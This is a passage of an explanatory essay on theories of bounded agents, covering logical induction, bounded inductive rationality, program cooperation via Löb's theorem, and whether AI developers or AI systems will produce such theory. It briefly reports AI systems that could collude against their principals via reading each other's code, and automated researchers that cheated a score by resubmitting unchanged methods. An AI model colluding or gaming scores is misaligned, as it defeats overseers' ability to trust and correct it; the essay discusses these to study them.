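The limiting prices are also coherent. The prices of theorems approach $1, those of contradictions approach $0, and those of sentences that the axioms leave open approach values in between. The limits form a distribution over complete theories, as Gaifman's conditions require. Symbols that the axioms don't mention, if the language includes them, can represent observations of the outside world. The limiting prices then predict a sequence of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture of programs does, up to a constant factor.

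The most useful theorem concerns prices before the limit. Suppose that a program returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but this general fact can't be proved from the axioms. It can be proved for any particular input by running the program, though each run takes far longer than the one before. The nth claim is that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n. If the claim's price on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and gain more than 5 cents. So the price on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof doesn't appear until day 2ⁿ or much later. The prices of the three possible outputs also approach a total of $1 before anyone knows which is right.

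Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy judging the unproved claims of his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Hardy could check some of the claims, and after enough turned out to be true, he had good reason to trust the rest. The theorem requires only that some program can write the claims down in polynomial time and that each has a proof.

A logical inductor can also assign prices to sentences about its own prices. Today's price for a sentence approaches today's expectation of its future price, so the market never predicts that it will become more confident. Today's price conditional on a later price above 95 cents is also at least about 95 cents. Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely only on proof. A logical inductor avoids the paradoxes because its self-trust holds approximately and in the limit. The day-n price of the sentence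 "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents so closely that no trader can predict which side it will fall on.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these results are asymptotic guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are replaced on finitely many days. Its prices could all be zero on day 23, or for the first billion days. The criterion therefore does not guarantee reasonable prices on any particular day.

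No program can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day by which the sentence's price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price had missed a deadline. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence were a theorem, and otherwise the price would approach something below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide, for any given sentence, whether it is provable from the axioms of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines. This argument doesn't rule out useful rates of convergence for narrower kinds of sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between speed and accuracy as an open problem.

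The algorithm is also very slow. Even with ten sentences and prices in whole cents, it has about 10²⁰ possible lists of prices to search. A better search would help, but every logical inductor must use more computing time than its traders. If it could set its prices in polynomial time, a trader could calculate the exact price of "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". The trader would then know whether the sentence was true and could gain at least 50 cents by buying or selling a share. The trader could exploit the market by doing this repeatedly, waiting for a proof each time before trading again.

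A logical inductor's lead over the deductive process is measured in days, but one day of setting prices may take longer than many days of searching for proofs. The inductor therefore saves computing time only on claims whose proofs take longer to find than its prices take to compute.

Unlike metareasoning, the algorithm also does not decide which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

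*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) gives upper bounds on the errors of a related predictor, Solomonoff's. It considers sequences in which only some of the bits follow a pattern, such as one where every second bit copies the bit before it. An earlier proof that the predictor learns to predict the copied bits gave no rate and depended on an unpublished result. The new bounds help show how much data a reasoner needs, but not how much computing time, because the predictor is uncomputable.

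### From beliefs to decisions

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to treat its prices as probabilities and maximise expected utility. But the agent must also estimate what would happen if it took options that it ends up rejecting, and it never finds out whether those estimates were right. It could test them by sometimes choosing at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't think rationality should require this.

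Their theory applies to an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and receives the actual reward. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. To be rational, the agent must meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
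- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known payment x, which varies by round, or the value of a remote binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict the digits, it should take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5.

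The two conditions lead to this behaviour. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. The payment is exactly x, so the agent can't go on rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the estimate must therefore be at least x or 0.5, whichever is larger. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average, which requires choosing correctly in almost every round. If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent earns 0.625 a round, compared with 0.5 for always making the same choice.

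Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

This allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a bad hypothesis is tested infinitely often, though increasingly rarely. If the first hypothesis on the list loses 0.4 on every test, its allowance permits about 19 tests in the first 1,000 rounds and about 36 in the first million. The agent's average loss per round from these tests becomes negligible.

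The theory also handles a decision that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know its own choice in advance. If it were going to choose the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it should take the second. If it were going to choose the second, the second would be worth nothing, so it should take the first. Such an agent therefore cannot exist. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the first option almost every time, because the hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct.

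As with logical induction, the agent needs more computing time than the programs it has to consider, though it may need only very slightly more. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that their agents are much easier to construct than bounded-optimal ones, but behave sensibly only in the limit. The theory also covers only the reward in the current round, so an agent that meets both conditions may ruin its later choices for a slightly better reward now. This is a serious gap in the theory for any agent that has to plan.

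### Estimates for a known range of problems

Logical inductors and the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learn from a sequence of questions as the answers come in. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts instead from average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on average over a given distribution. If a reasoner doesn't have the computing power to solve a problem exactly, the answer is uncertain to the reasoner and should have an expected value. An optimal polynomial-time estimator is an algorithm for calculating that value.

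Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes and asks whether the second-to-last digit of the larger prime is even. The product determines the answer, but no known efficient method can find it. If no efficient method can do better than guessing, a good probability estimate for "yes" is about 0.5.

Kosoy proves that these estimators exist in certain cases and that they share many properties with ordinary probabilities. The estimators themselves run in polynomial time, which a logical inductor cannot do, but someone has to specify the distribution of problems. Bounded optimality leaves the same choice to the designer. The choice is easier for products of random primes than for questions that come up in mathematical research.

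### Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Other agents are a particularly difficult source of logical uncertainty. If two programs can read each other's code, each has enough information to determine what the other will do, but working this out may require it to predict its own behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But the agents can also settle into almost any other pattern in which both do better than they could guarantee for themselves, so the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

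In a single game, one simple solution is a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. The program is fragile, because an extra blank line in one copy would make both defect.

A program known as FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof and defects too. The outcome is harder to see when FairBot plays another FairBot. If each simulated the other to predict its move, each simulation would contain another simulation, and neither program would ever finish.

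Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, avoids this regress. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that a given statement is true if it has a proof in that system, it can prove the statement itself. This is usually considered a limitation, because a system that could prove this implication for every statement could prove anything, including falsehoods.

Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement itself. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

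This argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit. A real program has to stop at some point, and the proof might be too long for it to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources to write and check proofs. Programs with limited proof searches can still cooperate in this way, as long as the limit leaves enough room for the proof. The programs can be written quite differently, because each depends only on what it can prove about the other's behaviour. Both can also do better than in the original game's only Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection.

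Such cooperation can be good or bad, depending on who is cooperating. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that AI systems able to read each other's code could collude against the people they are supposed to work for, in ways that people could not match or detect.

FairBot also doesn't distinguish between a proof it narrowly failed to find and one that doesn't exist. *Math for AI safety* suggests using logical induction to represent the states in between, by assigning the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" a probability that changes as the search continues. For some pairings of programs that rely on proofs alone, researchers have conjectured the outcome but not yet proved it.

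## Would building advanced AI produce the theory anyway?

The theories described so far came from people who set out to develop them. If ordinary work on building advanced AI would have led to the same understanding, their efforts at best produced it sooner.

*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, described problems that MIRI thought nobody could yet solve even with unlimited computing power. One was how an agent could model the world at several levels, from people and rocks down to atoms, and keep pursuing the same goal after discovering that atoms have parts. A reader objected that the problem takes this form only for an agent with unlimited computing power, which can replace all its rough models with one exact model. A limited agent has to keep several models and use a finer one only when the extra precision is worth the time. The reader thought nobody could build a general AI without getting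 this to work, and so expected AI researchers to solve it whether or not they worried about risk.

The same argument applies to bounded agents in general. It has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. A capable agent must use its limited computation well.
2. Developers therefore have to solve the problem of using computation well.
3. Solving that problem gives them a theory as well as a working system.
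4. The theory comes early enough, and in a suitable form, for safety work to use it.

### Does a capable agent have to use computation well?

In 2013, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its then-director Luke Muehlhauser met three critics of its strategy: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, machine learning graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a scientist who now runs the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

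Yudkowsky was worried about systems that try out many policies in simulation and keep whichever has worked best the last thousand times. Steinhardt answered that a system with no check on the robustness of its policies might be unfriendly, "but also it just wouldn't function". Yudkowsky wanted to believe this, but pointed out that human brains do function, even though evolution produced them by keeping whatever had worked before. In his view, brains have only a slight ability to examine themselves.

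Steinhardt thought brains were more robust than that, because no decision depends on one small part and a brain keeps working if somebody cuts part of it out. Yudkowsky agreed that brains tolerate the kinds of variation they evolved with, and a little more by accident. His example of a change outside that range was an environment full of high-fructose corn syrup.

Brains show that a capable agent doesn't need a designer who understands it, since they evolved without one. They are only weak evidence against the first premise, though, because they seem to ration their effort fairly well. The anchoring experiments described earlier are some evidence of this.

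Another of Yudkowsky's remarks even supports the premise. He argued that an AI's false beliefs tend to come to light because "reality bites back". If it thinks things fall upwards, its predictions will fail. A mistake in its goals causes no failed predictions, so the AI has no reason to correct it. Wasted computation is more like a false belief than a mistaken goal, because it causes delays and high bills, which developers will notice and try to reduce.

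How hard developers try to save computation depends on its price. Amodei mentioned that Google Maps works out each route from scratch, and Yudkowsky explained that the computing power was cheaper than the programming time needed to save it. An agent can still be capable if it wastes a great deal of cheap computation.

Language-model agents seem to do more work than simple tasks need. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes a request to give one icon on a web page the same markup as another. This takes a two-line edit, but an agent that has edited the site many times may first spend several minutes rereading the icon library and the project's files. Yin and Feng propose that an agent should estimate which files and steps a task needs, do the minimum, and look further only if a check fails.

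In a simulation of 121 edits, Yin and Feng's method succeeded every time, as did the most reliable alternative, but it cost 85% less. It also cost 16% less than an alternative that already adapted how much it read. These savings depend on the policies they programmed into the simulator, and they do not claim to have measured any deployed agent. But they found a milder form of the same over-reading in a live agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They also cite Ares, a method that chooses how hard a model should reason at each step. Ares used up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates as it reasons) with similar success. At that upper limit, the agent without Ares used more than twice as many reasoning tokens as it needed.

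Agents can also stop too soon. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave two agents a research question each, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half the money unspent, though they could check the balance and were encouraged to spend it. Neither paper had passed its agent's own review. The money had no other use, so almost any computation that might have improved the papers was worth doing.

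The first premise is therefore true only in a weak form. An agent must use computation well enough to be worth running. Current agents meet that standard even though they read far too much for some easy tasks and give up early on some hard ones.

### Learning how long to think

Even if advanced AI had to use computation well, developers would not have to work out how. They can let training find a policy for allocating computation, much as evolution did for brains. Language models, for example, learn through training how long to reason before answering.

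The usual method is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt the same problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and every 1,000 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.05. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Problem | Length of reasoning | Chance of a correct answer | Average score |
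|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1,000 tokens | 40% | 0.35 |
| Hard | 4,000 tokens | 70% | 0.50 |
| Easy | 1,000 tokens | 95% | 0.90 |
| Easy | 4,000 tokens | 96% | 0.76 |

Training makes long attempts more common on the hard problem and less common on the easy one. If the model can tell hard problems from easy ones, it learns to reason at length only when this is worthwhile. Metareasoning would lead to the same policy, because the extra 3,000 tokens add 0.30 to the score on the hard problem and only 0.01 on the easy one, while the length penalty subtracts 0.15 on both. But nobody has calculated these values, and the model need not represent them. Without the length penalty, the long attempt would score better on both problems, and the model would learn to overthink the easy one.

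This is bounded optimality by trial and error. The developer defines success as the score but has not derived the policy from that definition. The developer can easily measure the policy's average score on problems like those used in training, but it is much harder to predict what the same model will do with a six-day research project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had presumably learned to handle shorter tasks well, but they still misjudged how much exploration the project needed.

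So training can solve the problem without giving anyone a theory. Developers might still gain one in the process, and the participants in the 2013 conversation disagreed about how likely this was. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers first find an algorithm that works, then try to understand it, and use it anyway if that proves too hard. Steinhardt thought researchers alternate between the two. In his view, they usually have some theoretical reason for trying a method, have to understand part of it to debug it, and build up further justification over time. Yudkowsky accepted much of this but maintained that the main pressure was to improve performance.

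The work on wasted effort fits Steinhardt's description fairly well. To measure waste, Yin and Feng had to define what a task ought to cost. They take the cheapest sequence of actions that succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk of failure one is willing to accept. An agent's redundancy is then

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

An agent that uses five times the minimum has a redundancy of 4. Redundancy is a proper definition of good performance for a limited agent, and it came from a practical complaint about slow software. But for most real tasks nobody knows the minimum. Yin and Feng know it because they built the simulator. They also recommend their method because it does well in tests, not because they derived it from the definition.

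Epiplexity, the measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, is a better example of a theory that grew out of ordinary machine learning. But its main use so far is choosing training data, which developers needed to do anyway. Nobody building language models has had the same practical need for a theory of how an agent should treat its own unproved beliefs.

### Theory before and after practice

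MIRI's essay gives several precedents for working out a theory before anyone can use it. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church established what computers can and cannot do in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Shannon described perfect chess in 1950, nearly half a century before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. People who tried to formalise their ideas about chance ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave probability a firm foundation. According to the essay, the founders of the AI company DeepMind treated a theoretical thesis by one of them, Shane Legg, as a sign that it was time to start work on general AI. Legg had worked with Hutter on universal agents.

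The steam engine is the standard example on the other side. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient design in 1769. Sadi Carnot's theory of what limits such engines appeared only in 1824, and physicists put it into its modern form around 1850. Carnot showed that the highest possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures between which an engine works:

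1 − (temperature of the cold part) / (temperature of the hot part)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Engineers had improved their engines for more than a century without knowing that such a limit existed.

Whether a theory comes before or after practice is a separate question from whether anyone was aiming at it. Turing's theory of computation was a by-product of his attempt to settle a question in mathematical logic, not of building computers. Shannon wanted to explain how to program a chess machine, which is ordinary AI research. His paper supports MIRI's view that theory can come first, but it also supports the expectation that AI researchers would supply the theory. Carnot did aim at a theory, but he would have had little reason to without steam engines. The steam engine mainly shows that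 a technology can advance a long way before anyone understands its limits.

MIRI thought neural networks could have advanced far without probability theory too. Researchers would have invented rough substitutes, but found it harder to say when their methods work. For example, a system that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of zero can never learn that it is true, and anyone who knows the theory can look for such zeros. MIRI's view seems plausible, but we can't test it against history because neural-network researchers have always had probability theory.

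The expert systems of the 1970s provide a better test. These programs reasoned from hand-written rules and handled uncertainty with improvised methods. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's essay, argued in a reply to readers that the systems' builders could easily have concluded that nothing better was possible for real problems. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and these models replaced a whole class of improvised methods.

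Jacob Cannell, one of the readers, answered that graphical models had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, complicated expert systems stayed in use for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. If he is right, the theory was an improvement where it applied, but practical success in most areas came from other methods.

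Cannell also used computer graphics as an example of a successful field with little interest in formal analysis. Programmers there combine many special-purpose approximations and judge a new technique by trying it. But one of his own examples is a form of path tracing, which James Kajiya introduced in a 1986 paper. The paper gave an equation for the light leaving every point in a scene, and path tracing estimates the solution by following random rays. Programmers don't solve the equation exactly, but it defines the picture they are trying to approximate. A theory of bounded agents could be useful in the same way without replacing the heuristics.

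### What ordinary research leaves undone

MIRI accepted part of the case for an incidental solution. Soares and Fallenstein, who had granted that the foundations might emerge from normal research, looked for problems that such research was likely to miss. A problem had to meet four criteria:

- People can make progress on it now, without a working design for advanced AI.
- Few people are working on it, and normal AI research may not solve it.
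- A solution would help with building aligned systems (ones that reliably pursue beneficial goals) in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.
- People cannot safely leave it to AI systems.

They left out program verification, the use of proofs to check that software does what it should. They considered it crucial, but it already had an active research community.

The second criterion involves predicting what other researchers will do, and such predictions can be wrong. In 2013 Steinhardt argued that people would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, so they would have to find ways for it to learn them. He didn't know of anyone working on the general problem, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. But developers soon had strong commercial reasons to work on learned goals. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*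 (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions that Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons between answers to train Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023.

Steinhardt was right about the incentive. But commercial pressure produced a training method, while Yudkowsky had wanted a specification of goals that would keep working as an AI improved itself. He estimated that writing the specification was about 10% of the work and making the rest of the AI preserve it was the other 90%. The training method works on current models, but it is unclear how much it contributes to that 90%.

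In the same conversation, Amodei suggested that an AI's being safe might be somewhat correlated with its working at all. Yudkowsky agreed, but only because a safe AI has to work, and he thought a working AI could still be unsafe. If he is right, ordinary research will produce the parts of a theory that improve performance on the tasks developers test, and may leave out the parts that matter only later. For bounded agents, the first group includes how long to reason about a typical problem. The second might include what an agent does with a thousand times its usual computing power, or how it decides whether to trust a version of itself that it can't fully predict.

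A more basic difficulty is that if the theory is a by-product of building advanced AI, it may not be complete until someone has built it. The theory can be ready in time only if research on weaker systems produces it and it also applies to stronger ones. Karnofsky wanted the study of safe AI to become a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about this if he could see how, within five years, the world could go from nobody knowing how to build any general AI to everyone knowing how to build a safe one. Carnot's book came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and even after a much shorter delay, the theory would come too late for the first advanced AI systems.

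### Handing the theory to AI systems

Karnofsky answered the timing problem differently. He thought the theoretical questions were so hard that people should wait until better AI made them easier, perhaps by orders of magnitude. On this view, researchers can leave the theory until late because they will then be able to do it quickly.

AI systems can now do some of the mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten results from its model GPT-6 Astra. The company says each solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists coding theory, group theory and quantum complexity among the subjects of the model's results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the ten solutions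 took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model formalised the arguments afterwards.

Formalising a proof means writing it so that a program can check every step. A long informal proof can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A formal proof removes much of this difficulty. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, arguing that people who truly don't care which proof they get need not care what system produced it, provided that the system can't break out of the computer it runs on.

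For some open questions about bounded agents, a mathematician could state the question precisely and an AI system could then look for a proof, which people could check without trusting the system. Such questions might include how quickly a logical inductor can reach accurate prices for a particular kind of sentence, and whether certain pairs of programs that rely on proofs will cooperate.

However, many of the difficulties in the theory are in deciding what to define, such as the class of environments in bounded optimality. A formal check can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition was the right one.

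Soares and Fallenstein argued against delegating the theory, using Bayesian updating as an example. People could ask a very intelligent system for better and better approximations to Bayesian updating because they already have a precise account of what it should approximate. Before probability theory, they could only have asked for good ways to revise their confidence in claims, and would have had trouble telling whether the answer was any good. By contrast, people could safely get help with computer vision from an automated engineer with poor vision, since its mistakes would show up in tests. MIRI's essay adds that it is difficult to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning.

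The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows what automated research can achieve when tests do reveal the mistakes. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten known failings of language models, such as deception and flattery. For each failing, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

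The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score the square root of 0.64 × 0.01, or 8%, while an ordinary average would give 32.5%. A method therefore had to improve results on every benchmark to score well. Chen and colleagues checked the results on an additional benchmark that the agents could not see.

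The methods reduced all ten failings, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmark and to larger models. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failings, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

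The agents had to explain each method in a short paper before seeing its score, so they produced more than unexplained code. But they chose what to pursue mainly by what had scored well, which automates the search for heuristics. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failings that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Even with these failings, 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

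Agents did much worse on research without a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

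One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". When automated reviewers criticised the agents' drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same problems.

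Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models may do better. But choosing a definition for a theory of bounded agents is closer to this kind of work than to proving a theorem or raising a benchmark score, because it requires deciding what would count as an answer. The automated reviewers noticed many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers considered serious, which might mean that AI systems are better at judging research than at doing it. Both papers were poor, though, so the experiment cannot show whether the automated reviewers would have recognised a good one.

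Human reviewers could at least see that these papers had failed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more concerned about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. A mistaken definition of good reasoning could be such an error, because every theorem derived from it could still be correct.

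However, researchers could delegate only part of the task. A researcher could propose a definition, have an AI system work out its consequences, and revise the definition if any were absurd. Much of the case for the logical induction criterion already rests on the number of desirable properties that follow from it. If proving each such property cost a few hundred dollars, researchers could test many more definitions than they can now. Soares and Fallenstein also allowed that early advanced systems could do some of the remaining work if people could trust the results enough.

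This is a good reason to expect theoretical work to take less effort in the future, and it weakens the case for doing all of it in advance. But the work would still depend on people who want the theory, know roughly what it should do, and spend time judging the proposals. The theory would therefore come from deliberate research with better tools, rather than as a by-product of building advanced AI.

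## Have heuristic systems arrived first?

A few researchers worked on theories of bounded agents, but far more built capable systems without such a theory. Those systems are now well ahead of the theory. Whether they count as advanced AI depends on how one defines the term.

### Two forecasts

The first forecast in the 2013 conversation that MIRI published came from Luke Muehlhauser, who thought the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work. He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee limits on its behaviour, even if another would take less effort.

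He was right that developers would put performance ahead of guarantees, but today's leading systems are less of a kluge than he expected. Developers train one large neural network and use it to write software, translate documents and solve mathematical problems, instead of building a separate algorithm for each task. The improvised part is mostly the scaffold, the code around the network that gives it tools, instructions and memory.

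The second forecast fits this better. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if their supply were fixed. If the price halves every two years, a program that needs three times as much computation as its rival is only about three years behind. Using expert knowledge to save computation is therefore not worthwhile if it makes a program harder to scale up.

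Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same thing happened about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

These examples are weaker evidence for heuristic systems than they may seem, because several of the winning methods had good theories behind them. Chess search follows from the definition of the game, and the speech recognisers used an explicit probability model. The losing methods were the ones that relied on specialised knowledge. Sutton's history also counts against the other half of Muehlhauser's forecast, since general methods tend to replace collections of narrow algorithms.

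### How far the systems have come

The least demanding meaning of "advanced AI" is AI that can complete long tasks that would otherwise need an expert. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR tests agents on more than a hundred software tasks.

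The 50% horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later found an error that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to about a fifth. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes other evaluations that were meant to stay difficult for years but that AI systems saturated in months.

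By this definition, heuristic systems have arrived, at least in software. But a 50% horizon is a modest standard of reliability. An agent would finish a project of five consecutive tasks of that length only about 3% of the time if nobody repaired its failures.

A second meaning is AI that can do AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code had become the bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster.

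In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Current systems therefore do a large share of AI research work but have not yet replaced the people who direct it, as the rejected papers from Kirgis and colleagues' agents also suggest.

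The most demanding meaning covers all intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used this meaning, defining general AI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) in 2047. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

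Some researchers doubt that the current approach can lead to advanced AI. *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a different kind of system may reach that level first. That system could still be heuristic, though, since people can build a new architecture without being able to explain why it works.

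AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work falls between the second and third meanings of "advanced AI", and the evidence does not show that it exists yet. But every system that comes close to any of these standards is heuristic, and no comparable system has come from a theory of bounded agents. This does not prove that such a theory could never produce one, because almost all of the money and researchers have gone into heuristic systems.

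### The theory these systems do use

Calling these systems heuristic does not mean that their developers work without theory. The first stage of training a language model uses maximum likelihood, a standard principle of statistics. The developer looks for the network weights θ that make the training text as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ log p(next token, given the preceding tokens and θ)

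If the network gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is 2 bits. Raising the probability to 1/2 reduces the loss to 1 bit. Gradient methods calculate how the total loss would change with each weight, then move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

Reinforcement learning has a similar derivation. Let p(a) be the probability that the model makes attempt a, and R(a) the score for that attempt. The expected score is Σ p(a) R(a). Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of the expected score is Σ R(a) ∇p(a). Since ∇ ln p(a) equals ∇p(a)/p(a), this is the same as

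Σ p(a) R(a) ∇ ln p(a)

which is an average over the model's own attempts. The developer can therefore estimate it by sampling some attempts and scoring them, without knowing why some attempts score better than others.

Developers often subtract a penalty for how far this training moves the model from its earlier behaviour. The objective then has the same form as Ortega and Braun's, which includes a penalty on information. But developers usually use the penalty to stop the model from producing nonsense that happens to score well, and it does not measure how much the model has to compute.

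All of this theory explains how to improve a network on a chosen measure. It does not predict which abilities the network will gain or how the network will divide its effort on an unfamiliar problem, nor does it specify how confident the network should be about something it has not worked out. Theories of bounded agency address these questions.

The engineering of agents still lacks such a theory. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) suggests Simon's bounded rationality as a foundation for today's AI agents. He describes an agent as having a goal, a memory, an interface with its environment and a "policy generator" that works out what to do. He presents this as a way of organising the subject, and leaves a rigorous model of how policies, histories, budgets and constraints interact to future research.

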